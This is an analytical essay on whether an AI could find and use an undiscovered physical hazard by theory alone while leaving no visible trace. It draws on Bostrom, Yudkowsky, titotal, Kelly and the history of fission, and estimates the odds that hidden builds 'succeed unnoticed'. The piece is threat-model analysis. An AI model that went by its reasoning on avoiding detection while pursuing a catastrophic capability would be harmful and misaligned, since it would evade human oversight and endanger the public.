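# Could an AI find a hidden physical hazard by theory alone, without experiments that people would notice?

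## What it would take to find a hidden hazard and use it

A hidden hazard is an undiscovered physical effect that could cause a catastrophe. Nuclear fission was one until the end of 1938, when chemists in Berlin found that uranium nuclei could split. Less than seven years later, fission bombs destroyed much of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nobody knows whether other effects that dangerous remain undiscovered.

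Suppose an AI system has the whole published record of science, as much computing time as it can use, and no laboratory. Could it discover a hidden hazardous effect, confirm that it is real and work out how to cause it before anyone outside noticed? Or would it eventually need a measurement, machine or material that would reveal the project? The answer depends partly on how much anyone can learn about the physical world by thinking, and partly on how large and unusual the equipment is.

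### The urn and the easy bomb

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. It means that if technological development continues, humanity will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has first left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, which is roughly the present state of the world, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone abhors, no dependable mechanism makes states cooperate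 on global problems, and human motives vary so much that a few people would wreck civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He calls the hypothesis an open question, and thinks it unreasonable on present evidence to be confident that it is false.

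His first illustration, "easy nukes", is an alternative history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard and expensive to produce. In the illustration, a bomb needs only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right arrangement.

Bostrom uses the story to ask how a society could survive such a discovery, and he thinks it would fare badly. The story is just as relevant to secrecy. A visible trace is anything about a project that outsiders could notice, such as buildings, purchases, emissions, staff, or a sudden stop in publications. The real bomb leaves many visible traces because its fuel is so hard to make, but the easy bomb would leave almost none because every house already contains glass, metal and batteries. No inspector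 could pick out the one household assembling them for a bad purpose, and no government could take them all away. The most conspicuous thing in the story is the attempt to keep the secret. If the authorities closed the physics departments, the excluded physicists would wonder why, and some of them would work it out.

This shows only that a large explosion need not require a large factory. It is not evidence that an easy hazard exists. The atomic bomb needed a large factory because of the properties of uranium, and physicists learned this after they had conceived the bomb. Bostrom also imagines an intermediate case, "moderately easy nukes", in which five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky device. He doubts that this would be quite enough to threaten civilisation. Five people working for a year would leave some trace, though much less than a national programme does.

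A second category in the same paper, which Bostrom calls a Type-0 vulnerability, is closer to a hidden hazard in the strict sense. It is a technology with a hidden risk, where discovering the technology normally leads to devastation that nobody intended. This can happen when responsible people give a new technology the ordinary amount of scrutiny and go ahead. His clearest example is "surprising strangelets", in which a high-energy physics experiment sets off a process that turns ordinary matter into a different kind, called strange matter, and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this and judged the chance negligible, but Bostrom worries that the analysis could be wrong. If the disaster did happen, a mistake in the reasoning would be a far likelier explanation than an event that really was that improbable.

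That worry applies to any AI that searches for hazards on paper. A flaw in a long calculation can hide a real danger or produce an imaginary one. The strangelet case also shows that the experiment needed to settle whether a danger is real may itself cause the disaster. And a Type-0 risk can become deliberate, because whoever discovers the effect by calculation, before anyone triggers it by accident, can choose to cause it.

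Bostrom admits that the urn metaphor has limits. Some technologies are linked to each other, and many can be developed only after others. A hazard that depends on an instrument nobody has built yet is out of reach for now, however clever the searcher is.

### Four steps from idea to weapon

Real discoveries involve four separate steps: conceiving a hazard, confirming that it is real, designing a way to cause it, and building what the design needs. In "easy nukes", a single insight gives Szilard the idea for the bomb, certainty that it works and knowledge of how to make it, all at more or less the same moment.

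The first two are the easiest to confuse, but two cases from astronomy show the difference. In the nineteenth century, Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted. The astronomers Adams and Leverrier supposed that the gravity of an unseen planet was responsible and calculated where it should be, which led observers to Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also departed from the theory, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun, but Vulcan did not exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* relates, Mercury's orbit remained unexplained until Einstein's general relativity. The two planets were equally plausible in theory, and astronomers needed telescopes to find out that only Neptune was real.

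The wait between the first step and the second can be long. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson, a particle, in 1964, and experimenters discovered it in 2012, according to *The Rise of the Data Physicist* (2023), an opinion piece from the American Physical Society. The discovery took 48 years even though the field had many able people who very much wanted the answer.

Designing and building pose further difficulties. A physicist can be sure that an effect is real without knowing how to produce it outside a star, or can have a sound design but no way to get the material.

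### Three gaps in knowledge

What stops somebody from taking the first three steps at a desk? Three different kinds of ignorance can do it.

An uncomputed consequence is an effect that follows from known laws and data but that nobody has worked out. Similarly, someone can know the dimensions of a room and a tile without having worked out how many tiles to buy.

An unmeasured quantity is a number required for a prediction that nobody has measured well enough. For example, a traveller who knows an airline's exact weight limit still cannot say whether a suitcase will pass if nobody has weighed it.

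An unknown law is a regularity of nature that current theory doesn't include. Someone who has never seen water freeze has no reason to expect a full bottle to burst in the freezer.

Thought alone can in principle close the first gap, because all the facts needed are already known. Even so, such a gap can last for years. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could turn it into a general tool for editing genes. He takes this as a sign that many discoveries are held up more by a lack of ingenuity than by a lack of money. The example supports him less clearly than he suggests, because biologists spent part of those years in the laboratory finding out how the bacterial system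 works. But some of the delay probably was a failure to put two known facts together, and an AI that has read everything might well be good at that.

A calculation that is possible in principle can still face real obstacles in practice. Amodei himself points out that chaotic systems, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, cannot be predicted far ahead, and that even an incredibly powerful AI could see only slightly further than today's computers do. Most other interesting calculations need shortcuts. Smidt (2026), in *Daedalus*, describes simulation as structured guesswork about what might happen under given laws. She warns against treating simulations as "truth machines", because greater accuracy takes more computing and the results depend on the programmer's assumptions. Scientists at Los Alamos ran some of the first simulations of this kind, using random sampling to follow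 neutrons through fission reactions.

A simulation works out the consequences of the laws it is given, so it helps only with the first gap. If one of the reaction rates in the program is a guess, the output is a guess too, however precise it looks. If a law is missing from the program, running the simulation won't supply it.

The second and third gaps need observations. A shopping puzzle from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why. Suppose you spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. I can work out that you did not buy six oranges, but however clever I am, I would have to look in the bag to know whether you bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Amodei describes a similar problem in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists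 would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

An unknown law is also hard to find because nobody knows where to look. The usual sign of one is a failed prediction. *Getting It Right vs Getting It Done* (2024), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, explains that physicists predict the results of particle collisions to compare them with experiment, rather than to know the results in advance. A mismatch suggests that a new theory might be needed. A faster way of making predictions would not supply the experimental results needed for that comparison.

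However, the observations need not be new. The missing number may be in an old thesis on another subject, and the mismatch may have been on record for decades, with everybody blaming a faulty instrument. A system that reads the entire literature could find either without using any apparatus, leaving no visible trace at a laboratory or a supplier.

### How far thought can move the odds

Probability theory makes the limit on thought precise. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for how evidence should change a degree of belief, and its most convenient form uses odds. Odds of 1 to 99 on a claim mean a probability of 1 in 100. For two rival theories A and B and a piece of evidence E:

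P(A given E) / P(B given E) = ( P(E given A) / P(E given B) ) × ( P(A) / P(B) )

The last ratio is the prior odds, which is how probable one theory was relative to the other before the evidence came in. The middle ratio is the Bayes factor, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one theory than under the other. The left-hand side is the posterior odds. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2022) give a medical example in which one person in 15,000 has a certain condition. A particular eye feature appears in 70 per cent of people who have the condition and 7 per cent of those who do not, so the Bayes factor is 10. Finding the feature is good evidence for the condition, but the condition is still unlikely because the odds rise only from about 1 in 15,000 to about 1 in 1,500.

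Suppose two theories of a reaction in a hot gas agree about everything up to the highest temperature anyone has reached (the numbers in this example are invented). Above that temperature, the reaction dies away under the "fizzle" theory but feeds itself under the "runaway" theory. The runaway theory needs an extra assumption that most physicists find implausible, so its prior odds are 1 to 99.

Suppose the literature contains a thousand relevant experiments. Each result is exactly as probable under one theory as under the other, so each has a Bayes factor of 1, and their product is also 1. The odds after reading the whole literature are therefore still 1 to 99, and reading it a million times faster would not change them.

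Then somebody makes one measurement at a slightly higher temperature and sees a signal that has a probability of 0.9 on the runaway theory and 0.01 on the fizzle theory. The Bayes factor is 90, so the odds of a runaway rise to 90 to 99, a probability of about 48 per cent. If the measurement had shown no signal, the odds would have dropped to about 1 to 980. Either way, one afternoon's data would have changed the odds more than a thousand papers could. A second, independent measurement that also shows the signal raises the odds to about 82 to 1.

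Philosophers call this situation underdetermination. They distinguish a transient kind, in which the available evidence cannot decide between theories but later evidence may, from a permanent kind, in which no possible evidence could. Tulodziecki notes that many theories in the history of science were transiently underdetermined at one time or another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, anyone can invent many more hypotheses that fit all the existing data perfectly. Most are ridiculous, but only their low prior odds count against them. So an AI could probably invent a great many hidden hazards that no experiment has ever contradicted, but nearly all of them would be imaginary, like the planet Vulcan.

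Thinking still helps, because arguments can change the prior odds. According to the same entry, thought experiments seldom settle a matter in science, and their main role is to shift these odds by bringing people to agree that some possibility is not worth taking seriously. Thinking can also show which measurement would distinguish the theories with the least effort.

The two theories may not actually agree on the existing data. They are assumed to predict all known results equally well, but perhaps nobody has done the calculations to check. If a careful calculation showed that the runaway theory implies a faint effect in an experiment from forty years ago, the Bayes factor for that old result would no longer be 1, and the odds would change without any new observation. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a problem needs a new experiment or a better calculation.

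### Needed is not the same as noticeable

Even if only a new experiment can shift the odds, people might not notice that experiment. Physicists needed the Large Hadron Collider, a ring 27 kilometres round, to find the Higgs boson, but other necessary experiments have been small enough that no passer-by would have noticed them. In the nineteenth century, Foucault used an apparatus that fitted in a room to show that light travels faster in air than in water. Most physicists took this result as the end of the theory that light is a stream of particles.

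An experiment can be visible without attracting notice. Bostrom lists the factors that decide whether the police could stop a dangerous technology, including how observable the actions are and whether anyone could distinguish them from behaviour that nobody wants to forbid. A bench test in a university laboratory, for example, may be in plain sight but look like every other bench test in the building.

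An AI without a body might still be able to get experiments done. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes ordering materials, directing experiments and giving instructions to people, all through an internet connection. Such a system could get the measurement it needed, but people would have to make it. The orders, payments and human assistants involved would leave visible traces, though sometimes faint ones.

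How much confirmation someone needs also depends on what they would lose if the attempt failed. No government would build an enrichment industry based on an idea with a 1% chance of working. In the world of "easy nukes", a reckless person could try an idea with the same odds and lose only a battery if it failed.

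## The falling apple and general relativity: how far existing observations go

In his parable *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the boldest claim about how much a clever enough mind could learn from existing observations. He imagines a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human) that sees the world through a webcam, and claims that it would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. General relativity is Einstein's account of gravity, in which mass curves space and time and falling objects follow the curves. People had watched apples fall for thousands of years before Einstein finished the theory in November 1915.

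If a strong version of the claim is true, an AI with access to the scientific archives would seldom need a laboratory, and its search for hidden hazards might leave no visible trace. Much of the disagreement about the claim is over what it means to have a theory under consideration.

### The flickering stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, one star each second, in a pattern that carries a signal. The signal stops after a month and a half, and its 4,194,304 bits form a picture of another universe. The next picture arrives ten years later. By the third picture, scientists have a good working theory of the other universe's physics, and from the fifth onwards the pictures look much as they expect. The humans in the story represent an AI, and the senders represent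 the people who built it. Decades pass for the humans in what is only a moment for the senders. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently.

Parts of the plot fit this moral poorly. After ten years of work on the first picture, two theories of it survive. One treats it as a projection of objects in five dimensions, and the other as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. A planet of brilliant people cannot decide between them by thinking, but can once they have the first 128 bits of the second picture. Later, when the humans want to act in the senders' universe, they read the senders' physics papers and trick the senders' laboratories and one helper into making what they need. They get a long way by thought, but they also rely on others' experiments and labor.

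### Being on the list

Yudkowsky hedges the sentence about the apple by writing that general relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" next to Newton's mechanics. He could therefore mean only that the superintelligence would list general relativity among theories that might be true. A stronger reading is that the three frames would give it good grounds to believe the theory.

The weak reading is quite plausible. Yudkowsky notes that Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein needed it. A system that explores mathematics for long enough would also reach curved spacetime, possibly without ever seeing an apple. But a theory's presence on a list of candidates means less as the list gets longer. If a system considers a billion theories of gravity, at most one of them is right. The weak reading also covers only one of the four steps from idea to weapon, which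 is conceiving the hazard.

Yudkowsky's argument in *Einstein's Arrogance* would join the two readings. Picking one target out of a million takes about 20 bits of evidence, because each bit can halve the field and twenty halvings reduce a million to about one. Yudkowsky reasons that Einstein must already have had enough evidence to single out the equations of general relativity when he first thought of them, or he couldn't have got them right. He adds that it would be an odd coincidence if Einstein had exactly enough evidence to notice the theory and none left over to support it. This is a fair argument about a man who could work on only a few theories in his life, but it doesn't carry over to a machine that lists a billion, because the machine can include the right theory without having singled it out.

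The most thorough critique of the apple passage is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. He says he is attacking the strong reading. He accepts that an AI might write down the equations while playing with mathematics, but says a monkey at a typewriter might too. He cares about whether the AI could use what it learned from the frames to achieve anything.

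### What three frames hold

titotal begins by granting a good deal. He lets the AI work out how the image file encodes a picture, which is far from guaranteed. The first image then rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple has turned slightly by the second image, the AI can probably work out that it is looking at a solid object in three dimensions. The marks near the middle of the red shape have moved further than the marks near its edge, some marks have vanished at one side, and new ones have appeared at the other.

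Two frames give the apple's speed, but it takes at least three to show whether it is accelerating. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres by the third frame, which a webcam can easily detect.

After that, titotal argues, additional frames quickly become less informative. A few more strengthen the evidence that the acceleration is constant, but frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. More detail in each frame may not help either, just as a 400-megapixel camera in a pitch-dark room with the lens cap on records hardly more than a Game Boy's camera would.

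Yudkowsky accepts the principle behind this. He describes the theoretical limit by saying that one extra bit cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability. He adds that a repetitive message conveys no more than its compressed version, and that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it is not correlated with. He thinks human scientists are so far below this limit that it hardly matters.

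One ordinary colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels takes over seven million bits to store, while a physicist could write down the equations of general relativity in only a few thousand. But almost none of the bits in the frame depend on whether Newton or Einstein was right. At the Earth's surface, the relativistic correction to the pull of gravity is about seven parts in ten billion. Over a fall of two centimetres, that comes to less than the width of an atom, while one pixel of the webcam image might cover a millimetre. Every pixel would look the same under either theory, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the film doesn't change the odds between them.

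### Two apples, with the sum redone

General relativity includes Newton's law of gravity as a very good approximation, so titotal also asks whether the AI could get as far as Newton. According to Newton, any two masses attract each other with a force

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant of nature, m₁ and m₂ are the masses, and r is the distance between them. Two apples that fall side by side should therefore drift together. A film shows them falling in parallel, which looks like evidence against Newton to a viewer who has never heard of the Earth.

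titotal's example has two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart:

F = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹) × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

a = F / m = (2.7 × 10⁻¹²) / 0.1 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared

He gives about 2 × 10⁻¹² for both. His force is roughly right, but his acceleration is more than ten times too small, apparently because he forgot to divide by the mass of the apple. The slip affects two other figures. Alone in empty space, the apples would meet after about 30 hours, where he has 5 days. In ten seconds each would move about 13 angstroms, where he has one. (An angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a hydrogen atom.)

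The correction does not weaken his argument. Thirteen angstroms is still about a millionth of a one-millimetre pixel, and three frames last less than a tenth of a second. His comparison with the wind depends on the gravitational force between the apples, which he had nearly right. A gentle breeze pushes an apple with about 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times that force. Averaging a vast number of films would not remove the effect of the wind either, because two apples close together disturb the air between them and might drift together for that reason alone.

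In 1798, Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a room, using 160-kilogram balls, a rod on a wire that twisted under tiny forces, and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal's main lesson from this is that to learn about one cause, an experimenter must remove or hold steady all the others, which nobody does by accident while being filmed by a webcam.

The film also fits many other explanations. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might simply accelerate unless something stops them. To arrive at Newton's law, the AI would have to suppose that an unseen object, about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, lies below the frame with its centre thousands of kilometres away. Ockham's razor, the preference for theories with fewer extra assumptions, favours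 the other explanations. Even if the AI guessed that masses attract, it couldn't tell whether the force weakens with the square or the cube of the distance, because the film never shows the force at two distinguishable distances.

titotal then admits to a trick. The two sample pictures in his post, an apple and a patch of grass, are computer graphics, and neither program contained Newton's gravity or Einstein's.

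His spaceship is a strange choice of rival explanation, though, because Einstein started from the same idea. Somebody in a closed room cannot tell whether gravity is pulling them down or the room is accelerating upwards, and Einstein took this as a clue to what gravity is. So the observation might well help the AI think of general relativity, even though it gives the AI no reason to believe Newton. This supports the weak reading but does not change the case for the strong one.

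### What readers replied

Readers of titotal's post defended the apple example in several ways. One argued that general relativity might be the simpler theory, so a superintelligence could favour it from the start. Its central equation fits on one short line, and it looks complicated only to people who have not spent lifetimes with the mathematics. On this view, the number of lines in a computer simulation is a bad measure of simplicity, because a simple law can be very hard to compute. titotal agreed that general relativity was the natural choice for somebody who knew everything Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but did not believe it would be for a mind that had seen only three pictures.

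Another reply was that the inverse-square law is a natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads evenly from a point weakens with the square of the distance. titotal accepted this as a reason to consider the law, but asked where the film showed that gravity varied with distance at all. Someone also suggested that the apple's colours might reveal the physics of light, and he answered that a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, far too few for a spectrum.

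The most technical reply appealed to Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express, gives shorter programs higher prior odds, and updates on the data. Even if the laws of physics fit into a kilobyte and the pictures supply megabytes, the data might not be enough, because, as another reader pointed out, a law of gravity doesn't predict any pixels by itself. The program must also specify that there is a camera, a planet of a certain size, and an apple in front of the lens. That takes far more description than the law does, so a program with a clumsier law and a simpler description of the camera could easily be shorter overall. The ideal procedure would also need unlimited computing power, so it is a poor guide to what any machine could do.

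One of Yudkowsky's defenders declined to defend the three-frames claim because he thought it might be an overstatement and that nothing important depended on it. That seems right, since a real AI would have the whole scientific literature, and Einstein is a much better example of what a thinker can do with that.

### What Einstein had on his desk

Einstein found general relativity without running experiments, and Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Speed* reconstructs how. Einstein had built special relativity on the idea that nobody in a closed room can tell how fast the room is moving, and he tried to extend this idea to acceleration. He also wanted his theory to explain why inertial mass (how strongly an object resists a push) always equals gravitational mass (how strongly gravity pulls on it). The new theory had to agree with special relativity and conserve energy and momentum. Einstein spent years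 learning the mathematics of curved spaces, wrote down the simplest equations that met these requirements, and found that they gave the right orbit for Mercury.

Yudkowsky describes Einstein as studying the laws that physicists already had, learning what laws of physics tend to be like, and using this to guess the next one. He does not call this pure thought. Einstein added no data, but the existing laws summarised a huge number of measurements, far more data than a falling apple provides. Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism alone rested on decades of work with magnets, wires and batteries.

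Mercury's orbit helped to steer Einstein towards general relativity as well as to confirm it. Yudkowsky also writes that, as far as he knows, Einstein used Mercury only at the end, and that Einstein made no mistake which needed further experimental evidence to correct. But in 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso used an earlier version of the theory to calculate how far Mercury's orbit should shift, and got less than half of the observed amount. In November 1915 Einstein told the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that this failure was one of his reasons for abandoning that version. The measurements were already in print, so his case still shows how much a thinker can do with old data.

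Yudkowsky returns to the example with Nate Soares in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the world waited eight years for a test of general relativity on new data. The test came when astronomers photographed stars near the sun during the eclipse of 29 May 1919 and measured how far the sun's gravity had bent the starlight. In their view, the wait did not delay any real progress, because the orbit of Mercury had already shown that the theory was right, and scientists gave that evidence too little credit because the data were older than the theory.

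Einstein presented the final equations in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse, not eight. "Eight years" is right only if the count starts in 1911, when he published an earlier prediction about starlight that was half as large as the final one. If astronomers had made a good measurement before 1915, it would have counted against him.

The main point still holds despite the correction. General relativity has no adjustable number that Einstein could have set to match Mercury's orbit, so the match was strong evidence for the theory. It may have been better evidence than the eclipse. Yudkowsky and Soares say the eclipse result agreed precisely with the theory, but in 2008 Yudkowsky had called the measurement too imprecise to be reliable and its good result essentially luck.

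Einstein's old evidence was one number, but obtaining it took a century and a half of careful observing and a great deal of arithmetic. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slowly around the sun, and by 1915 astronomers knew that it moved about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. titotal gives an older figure of 38.) Mercury orbits the sun about 415 times a century, so the excess is roughly a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit. Leverrier found it in 1859 by comparing records of Mercury crossing the face of the sun, the oldest of which dated from 1697. He also had to subtract the pull of the other planets, whose effect is over ten times as large.

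An AI could use all such work without repeating it, but only where somebody has already measured the right thing precisely enough. Einstein was lucky to have Mercury, which orbits where the sun's gravity is strongest. Relativity's effect on the orbit of Venus is about a fifth as large, and that orbit is so nearly circular that its closest point to the sun is hard to locate. A hidden hazard that appears only under conditions nobody has ever created would have left no evidence in existing records.

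Einstein's success also doesn't show how often this kind of reasoning fails. Yudkowsky himself warns that history books record the people who reached the truth first with little evidence, and he asks readers to remember the famous cases in which armchair reasoning failed. In one of them, Leverrier predicted a nonexistent planet, Vulcan, from the same orbit of Mercury.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks that hopes for superintelligence rest on confusing intelligence with work. In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, he uses "thinkism" to mean the idea that a mind can solve any problem by thinking about it cleverly enough. He was answering predictions that a new superintelligence would cure diseases and invent advanced nanotechnology within days.

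Kelly argues that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. If physicists became a thousand times smarter but had no collider, he writes, they would "know nothing new". Simulations can run fast, but people still have to check them against real systems, which run at their own speed.

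Kelly is right about unmeasured quantities and unknown laws, but "nothing new" goes too far because it leaves out consequences that no one has computed yet. In 1915 Einstein learned something very new about gravity without any new apparatus. Kelly's argument is also about speed, and an AI trying to stay hidden might not be in a hurry.

In *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, the futurist Michael Anissimov points to inventions that came long after people had the parts. Ancient civilisations could have made hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears, around 100 BC, and nobody made anything of similar complexity for 1,400 years. Anissimov suggests that a cleverer mind would have combined the parts sooner.

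He also believes that conclusions may need less data than people suppose. In one study, half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, which holds about 168 bits. This example is weaker than it looks because the participants had seen Napoleon before, and choosing one face out of the ten thousand or so that somebody might know takes only about 14 bits. They could identify a familiar face from the picture, but could not have learned a new one from it. Similarly, an AI may recognise a known effect in poor data, but one that looks for an unknown effect has no earlier example to compare with the data.

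Anissimov agrees with Kelly on the central point, that science needs experiments and models need physical checks. He disagrees about the pace, arguing that a superintelligence could run experiments faster, run many at once, use less material for each, and choose the most informative ones. He describes a laboratory robot that runs 1,536 chemical tests in one cycle, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. He also imagines an AI testing millions of hypotheses at the same time in one small building.

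Shrinking an experiment helps with secrecy as well as speed, since a small building attracts less attention than a large one. But some experiments cannot be made smaller. Cavendish needed heavy balls because the force he wanted to measure grows with mass. An effect that appears only above a certain size or temperature will not show up in a droplet, however good the sensors are.

Yudkowsky and Soares make similar concessions. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of riding to the shop and back on a horse. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, which makes it only two and a half times as quick, because an hour still goes on choosing the groceries. Fast thinkers would likewise find themselves waiting for experiments. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect such thinkers to attack the wait itself, and they list six ways to do so:

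- realise that earlier observations already contain the answer
- find a quicker test that is just as reliable
- run many quick but less reliable tests in parallel
- combine many tests into one and untangle the complicated results afterwards
- build equipment that performs the experiments much faster
- take the ten best guesses, build a device that works whichever of them is true, and skip the tests

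Only the first and the last remove the need for an experiment. The other four change its speed or form, and each still needs apparatus and someone or something to operate it. Einstein used the first with Mercury, and it works when the right measurement already exists. The last would be far more useful to an AI that wanted to stay unnoticed, because it is meant to work even when no such measurement has been recorded.

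### Building for every guess

Suppose a design depends on five untested assumptions, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right (the figures are invented). If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The designer should then expect the design to fail about two times out of three, despite being fairly sure of each assumption.

Suppose the designer builds five designs, each with its own five assumptions, and needs only one to work. The chance that all of them fail is 0.67⁵, about 14 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 86 per cent. This is a good argument for building on several guesses at once, as long as the designs are independent.

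Designs by one designer are rarely independent. If they all rely on the same wrong reaction rate, they all fail. The table gives the chance that at least one design works when all the designs share some of the five assumptions.

| Assumptions in common | One design | Five designs | Ten designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 86% | 98% |
| 1 | 33% | 74% | 80% |
| 3 | 33% | 51% | 51% |
| 5 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

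A single shared assumption caps the whole effort at 80 per cent, however many designs the builder adds. People often don't notice the assumptions they share, so a designer may believe that the first row applies when the third does.

Even this overstates the value of the "ten best guesses", because they are usually different answers to the same questions. With five questions, each with a favoured answer at 80 per cent and one alternative at 20 per cent, there are 32 possible combinations of answers. The five most likely combinations cover about 66 per cent of the probability, and the ten most likely cover about 82 per cent. If the true answer to any of the questions is one that nobody listed, no design based on these 32 combinations will work.

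Yudkowsky and Soares support the idea with the example of GPS satellites. They say engineers programmed the satellites with two clocks, one corrected for relativity and one not, so that the system would work either way. But the engineers had to cover only two possibilities, both written down in advance, and a second clock was easy to add. They could also check which clock was right against clocks on the ground. Someone with ten rival theories of an unfamiliar reaction might need ten different materials, and no single device could hold them all.

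Separate builds also mean more purchases, more deliveries and more people who might talk. Suppose each build has a 10 per cent chance of attracting attention. The chance that nobody notices is then 90 per cent for one build, 59 per cent for five and 35 per cent for ten. With the ranked guesses above, the chance of succeeding unnoticed is about 29 per cent for one build, 39 per cent for five and 29 per cent again for ten. The builder could instead try the designs one at a time and stop when one works. The builder would learn from each failure which assumptions to drop, but that is a series of experiments, and a failed attempt to release a large amount of energy may be hard to hide.

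## The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1945

The atomic bomb is a closer parallel to a hidden hazard than Einstein's theory of gravity, which gave nobody a weapon. A physicist conceived the bomb's principle on paper in 1933, when nobody knew of a nuclear reaction that could make it work. Within twelve years, bombs based on it had destroyed two cities. Theory and measurement alternated during that time. Chemists discovered the missing reaction by accident in 1938, theorists explained it within weeks, and physicists then spent five years measuring values that had been guesses in the first bomb calculation.

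### A chain reaction with no element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. Szilard reasoned that if one neutron could make a nucleus release energy and two neutrons, those two could do the same to two more nuclei, and the number of neutrons would double at every step. Eighty doublings are enough to reach every nucleus in about half a kilogram of uranium.

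He needed no apparatus for this, and leading physicists of the time disagreed with him. According to the Nuclear Museum, Ernest Rutherford called the use of nuclear energy "moonshine", Einstein compared it to shooting in the dark at scarce birds, and Niels Bohr thought the chance remote. Most physicists believed that a large release of nuclear energy would require "some new phenomenon", according to a later summary quoted in *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008), and they were right.

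Szilard did not know which element would multiply neutrons. He favoured beryllium, later suspected indium, and was wrong about both. He wanted to test the elements one by one but could not find the money. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that the patent might as well be withdrawn. He had described what a dangerous reaction would look like, but five years later he still had no evidence that one existed.

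### The discovery nobody was looking for

By then several laboratories had been splitting uranium for years without knowing it. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding one element after another with neutrons. Often a nucleus would absorb the neutron, and then one of its neutrons would turn into a proton, making it the next element in the periodic table. Uranium, number 92, was the heaviest element known, so Fermi hoped to make number 93.

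Fermi expected one or two new radioactive substances and found more than four, each with its own half-life (the time in which half of a substance decays). He compared the one with a 13-minute half-life to heavy elements from uranium down to lead, and it matched none of them. In his paper, *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92*, he cautiously suggested that it was a new element and admitted that some of the chemical evidence was not very strong. The substance was actually technetium, element 43, a fragment of a split nucleus.

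Fermi stopped at lead because physicists believed that a neutron could knock nothing larger than an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons) out of a nucleus. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, explains that this belief had respectable theoretical support. Any charged fragment that leaves a nucleus must get through an electrical barrier, and George Gamow had shown in 1928 how to calculate the probability that it will do so. For uranium hit by a slow neutron, his theory makes a split into two equal halves 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as likely as the release of an alpha particle. The arithmetic is correct, but the model wrongly assumes that the neutron strikes one cluster of particles and leaves the rest of the nucleus undisturbed. Calculating more precisely would not have exposed this error.

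Chemists made a separate mistake by expecting elements beyond uranium to behave like the transition metals, as Sime (2015) points out in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission*. Some fission fragments did behave that way, so for four years leading chemists were sure they were looking at new heavy elements, and physicists saw little reason to question their own theory. The measurements were also messy because uranium's ordinary decay products grew back within hours of being removed and swamped the counters, as Emilio Segrè, a member of Fermi's group, recalled in *Physics Today* (1989).

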